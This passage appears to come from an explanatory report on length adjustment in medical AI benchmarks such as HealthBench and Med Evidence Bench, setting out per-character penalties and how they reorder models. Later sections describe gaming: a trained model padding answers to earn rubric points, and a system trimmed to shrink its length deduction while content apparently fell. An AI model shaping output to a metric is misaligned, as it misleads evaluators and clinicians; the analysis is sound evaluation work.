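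Human judgements could settle some of this, but there are few of them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on individual criteria, and the panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts tend to agree with each other. They didn't make the same comparison for the overall ratings, which are the evidence that the trained model got worse. Chen and colleagues had no human checks, and they cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer. At that price, checking both models' answers to Mahmoud and colleagues' 500 prompts would cost about $4,000, though doctors would probably charge more.

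## Length adjustment in current benchmarks

Checking every claim in an answer takes a lot of work, so some benchmarks use a simpler guard against padding. They count the characters in each answer and deduct points from long ones. This correction, called length adjustment, removes the part of a score attributed to answer length and can change which model ranks first.

### How HealthBench charges for length

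OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 scenarios and about 48,000 criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context, and instruction following. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that even leading models handle poorly.

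HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and contains only requests from clinicians. OpenAI chose the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). In about a third of the cases, doctors were trying to provoke a bad answer. Answers written by doctors scored 43.7 out of 100, and those from ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's best system at the time, scored 59.0.

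In all these sets, a model grader works out an answer's rubric coverage, s, subtracting points for listed faults. The length adjustment is

> adjusted score = s − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, so each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784, which lowers the score by 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. The adjustment doesn't change the score of a 2,000-character answer, and it raises the scores of shorter ones.

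Suppose a rubric has ten desirable criteria worth ten points each. HealthBench Professional deducts 0.29 points for an added 100-character sentence, so the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of satisfying an unmet criterion. The break-even chance is about 8 per cent on HealthBench Hard, and was about 2 per cent for a 100-character passage in the TREC example from 2003. As in TREC, a false sentence incurs no larger deduction than a true one of the same length, unless a criterion with a negative weight covers the error.

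The adjusted score also makes up a fifth of an index of medical AI in *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026). The collaboration left out the original HealthBench because it didn't distinguish well enough between the eight models they tried. They adjust each answer's score before averaging and clip only the final average to between 0 and 100, so a single long answer can score below zero.

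In the index's first ranking of 22 models, Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 49.1 to 48.9. That 0.2-point lead equals one point on HealthBench Professional, which a model could gain by meeting the same criteria in answers 340 characters shorter.

### Two models that change places

In a November 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered every question three times with extended reasoning switched off, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. The length adjustment lowered Claude's score on HealthBench Professional by 10.18 points. Because the adjustment is a fixed amount per character, the average length of a model's answers can be calculated from the gap between its adjusted and unadjusted scores. Claude's answers averaged about 3,460 characters above the 2,000 allowed (0.1018 divided by 0.0000294).

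| Benchmark | Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Implied mean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 5,460 |
| Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 3,120 |
| Hard | Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,810 |
| Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,670 |

On HealthBench Professional, Claude led GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the length adjustment and trailed it by 1.3 after. Claude's answers were about 2,350 characters longer on average. They earned about 2.4 extra points for every 1,000 extra characters, and the adjustment deducted 2.9. The two models would have tied if c had been about a fifth lower, at 0.0000238 instead of 0.0000294.

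The 2,000-character starting point does not affect the models' order, since raising it to 3,000 would increase both scores by 2.94 points. On HealthBench Hard, the models scored almost the same before the adjustment and more than nine points apart after it, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were short enough to gain points.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fit the formula. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the HealthBench Hard scores from OpenAI's preview of the model as 31.1 unadjusted and 33.1 adjusted, with a mean length of 1,751 characters. That is 249 characters under the allowance, which adds 1.95 points at the HealthBench Hard rate. The mean length is also close to the 1,670 characters implied by the November comparison.

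The scores themselves agree less well. OpenAI's unadjusted 31.1 is more than seven points below the 38.59 in the table, a bigger difference than the adjustment made to either figure. The grader and the model's settings could both contribute to the gap. On HealthBench Professional, LLM Reference lists an adjusted score of 60.5 from OpenAI's July launch, compared with 59.08 in November. The site warns that OpenAI's results aren't comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards, so the companies' own numbers can't show which model is ahead.

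### Adjusting by regression

Earlier benchmarks estimated the effect of length from the grader's choices. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts AlpacaEval's win rates for length. A regression predicts which of two answers the grader will prefer, based on the identity of the models, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the request. The adjusted win rate is the one the regression predicts when the difference in length is zero.

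For example, suppose a model's longer answer has a 62 per cent chance of winning a typical comparison. Such a regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which here is 0.49. If the regression's length term accounts for 0.30 of this, 0.19 remains, or a win rate of about 55 per cent at equal length.

This method doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty per character. But the regression is fitted to answers that models wrote, so if the longer answers were also more informative, it may count some of the effect of the information as an effect of length. AdapAlpaca avoids the regression by comparing answers of similar length.

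A fixed penalty for length, such as HealthBench's, has a practical advantage over a regression because a developer can calculate the deduction for any answer in advance, without refitting anything when a new model joins the ranking.

### Estimating the price of a character

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* that OpenAI based the length-adjustment rate for HealthBench Professional on how scores changed with length when models wrote more or less verbosely. The researchers used the same approach on their own benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, and describe it in detail.

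Med Evidence Bench has 1,217 open-ended questions, all in Chinese. Of these, 852 are standardized scenarios that explicitly state the question and the facts needed to answer it. The other 365 use real laboratory reports, from which the model must infer the clinical problem. Doctors wrote the scoring criteria and linked each medical claim to a passage in a guideline or another approved source. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, or zero if it contains any listed safety-critical error.

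For the length test, Zhao, Yang and colleagues gave a random third of the questions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max with three instructions. One asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one asked only for an interpretation, and one asked for a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters with the concise instruction to 1,905 with the detailed one, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519.

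Scores rose with length for both models on both kinds of question. The table gives the increase per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Standardized scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 (0.056–0.104) | 0.052 (0.033–0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 (0.024–0.060) | 0.057 (0.033–0.083) |

The average is 0.058 per 1,000 characters, or 5.8 points out of 100. That is about twice the rate for HealthBench Professional, but the two aren't directly comparable because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter. Each estimate comes from a straight line fitted to only three points, which is too few to show reliably whether the benefit levels off.

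Zhao, Yang and colleagues then applied this rate to ten models. They replaced the fixed allowance of 2,000 characters with the median length of all ten models' normal answers, which was 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. The minimum adjusted score was zero, and answers with a safety-critical error stayed at zero however short they were.

The length adjustment didn't change the ranking of the ten models on the real-world scenarios. OpenEvidence, a medical system, stayed first as its score fell from 0.447 to 0.424, and Baichuan-M4 stayed second as its score rose from 0.374 to 0.386. On the standardized scenarios, the rankings before and after adjustment had a rank correlation of 0.93. Kimi-K3 rose from 0.442 to 0.456 and took second place from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which fell from 0.453 to 0.407. Only 0.011 had separated second place from fourth before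 the adjustment, so a modest correction could reorder those models.

The estimates also suggest that one rate doesn't suit every model. On standardized scenarios, DeepSeek gained nearly twice as much per character as Qwen. A shared rate of 0.058 therefore corrects too little for DeepSeek's length and too much for Qwen's.

### The slope includes useful content

Asking a model for a detailed answer changes what it says as well as how much it writes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their slope combines the two effects and describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length.

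Many of their criteria require an answer to state a rule from a guideline and name the source, though the prompts don't ask for this. A model that writes a longer interpretation may be more likely to include both. If it does, it earns those points by being more complete, but the slope includes the gain as an effect of length.

Even a perfect grader would therefore produce a positive slope. The grader for Med Evidence Bench agreed with the majority of three doctors on 94.5 per cent of criteria, so much of the slope may well reflect content rather than length bias. But that check used only one model's answers to real-world scenarios, and the researchers don't give separate figures for concise and detailed answers. Measuring length bias alone would require a test like Soumik's, which presents the same facts at two lengths.

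Estimating the rate this way could penalize length most heavily on questions where short answers leave out the most. The more quickly extra text satisfies criteria, the steeper the slope, and the more the evaluator deducts for each character.

HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional adjust for length at different rates, which can change how large an improvement appears. A medical version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, trained partly on rubrics, scored 18.9 points higher than the original on HealthBench Hard before adjustment but only 6.8 points higher afterwards. On HealthBench Professional, its lead fell from 12.3 points to 8.9. The adjustment removed almost two thirds of the gain on HealthBench Hard and about a quarter on HealthBench Professional. At the HealthBench Professional rate, it would have removed about a quarter of the gain on HealthBench Hard too.

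### Shortening answers to suit the score

Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, which built MDIA, a medical system in which several AI agents pass a case between them. One version's answers averaged 4,383 characters and scored 61.66 on HealthBench Professional, graded by GPT-5.4. For a later version, the builders told the agent that writes the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the agent that checks it to trim any answer over 3,000.

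The instructions allowed the agents to remove introductions, filler, and headings over a single sentence, but required them to preserve drug doses, score thresholds, time limits, warning signs, and possible diagnoses. The average answer shrank to 2,789 characters, and the score rose to 62.72.

That 1.1-point rise came from a smaller length deduction, not from the shorter answers meeting more criteria. Removing 1,594 characters reduces the deduction by about 4.7 points, so the unadjusted score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, from roughly 68.7 to 65.0. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the cuts preserved the important content because the number of answers scoring zero dropped from 83 to 80. But an answer can lose several required points without its score falling to zero, so that count can't rule out a loss of content.

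A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the shorter answers lower, at 65.85 compared with 67.71. A footnote in the paper reverses these figures and calls the change an improvement, but the results tables and the discussion both describe a decline. With either grader, the change was smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about two points in each score, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the shorter version was better overall.

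The builders also grouped their answers by length. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco say that these answers left out required clinical facts. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71. If these are scores before the length deduction, the deduction would put the 2,000-to-3,000 group ahead of the longer one, by roughly 67 to 64, which would explain why the builders chose the shorter target.

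Very short answers may also have scored badly for reasons other than their length. The system didn't answer the same question at several lengths, so some short answers may have been refusals or replies to questions it couldn't handle. Still, the results suggest that a length penalty isn't a good reason to write as little as possible.

### What a charge on characters misses

The three answers about the seasons show the main weakness of a per-character penalty, which is that it doesn't distinguish errors from correct facts. The short answer has 133 characters and the two long ones have 338 and 339. At the rate for HealthBench Professional, each long answer loses 0.6 points relative to the short one, although one contains five errors and the other adds correct facts. The correct long answer still scores much higher, but only because it covers more of the teacher's points.

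The length penalty at least breaks the tie between the short answer and the flawed one, which both cover three points. It would do the same if all the extra text in the flawed answer were true but unnecessary.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the length penalty can also apply to clinically useful text, such as references, caveats, and patient-specific warnings. They want clinicians to test how quality changes with length, and suggest exempting references and supplementary material. They built a system that wrote long answers, so they have an interest in this change, but their objection holds wherever a rubric is incomplete. In the acetaminophen example, the warning to count every medicine that contains the drug adds about 42 characters and lowers the score by 0.12 points. A model easily regains those points if a criterion asks for the warning, but if the doctors who wrote the rubric forgot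 it, the model scores slightly higher by leaving it out.

The bonus for short answers can also become too generous. If the formula were applied literally, a model that returned only empty replies would get an adjusted score of 5.9 on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. The original Gemma 4 31B scored only 18.5 on HealthBench Hard after adjustment in the November comparison. An evaluator could avoid this by giving no bonus to answers below 2,000 characters, or by limiting it to answers that meet a minimum set of criteria.

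Despite these faults, a per-character penalty has advantages. Counting characters costs almost nothing, while checking the claims in 525 answers from each of InclusionMed's 22 models would cost about $46,000, based on the estimate of $4 per answer that Chen and colleagues cite. Automated checkers cost less but make mistakes. The character count is also exact, and anyone with both scores can undo the adjustment or try a different rate, as the calculation for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

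Length adjustment can also expose padding that coverage scoring rewards. In one pair of training runs, a model rewarded for each criterion separately scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before adjustment, compared with 50.5 for a model that received a single overall rating based on the same kind of criteria. After adjustment, the first model scored 3.8 and the second scored 31.9. The first model's answers were about twice as long, so it had used about 4,300 extra characters per answer to gain fewer than six points.

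Checking claims catches errors that a character count can't detect, but padding an answer with true claims can still raise its factual precision. To discourage both errors and padding, an evaluator needs to check the claims and also either penalize length or test relevance.

An evaluator could check a sample of answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to learn what the 2,350 extra characters in Claude's answers contain, which the adjusted scores don't show. Checking 50 answers from each model would cost about $400 by the same estimate. If most of the extra text were true and useful to a clinician, the adjustment would have ranked the wrong model first.
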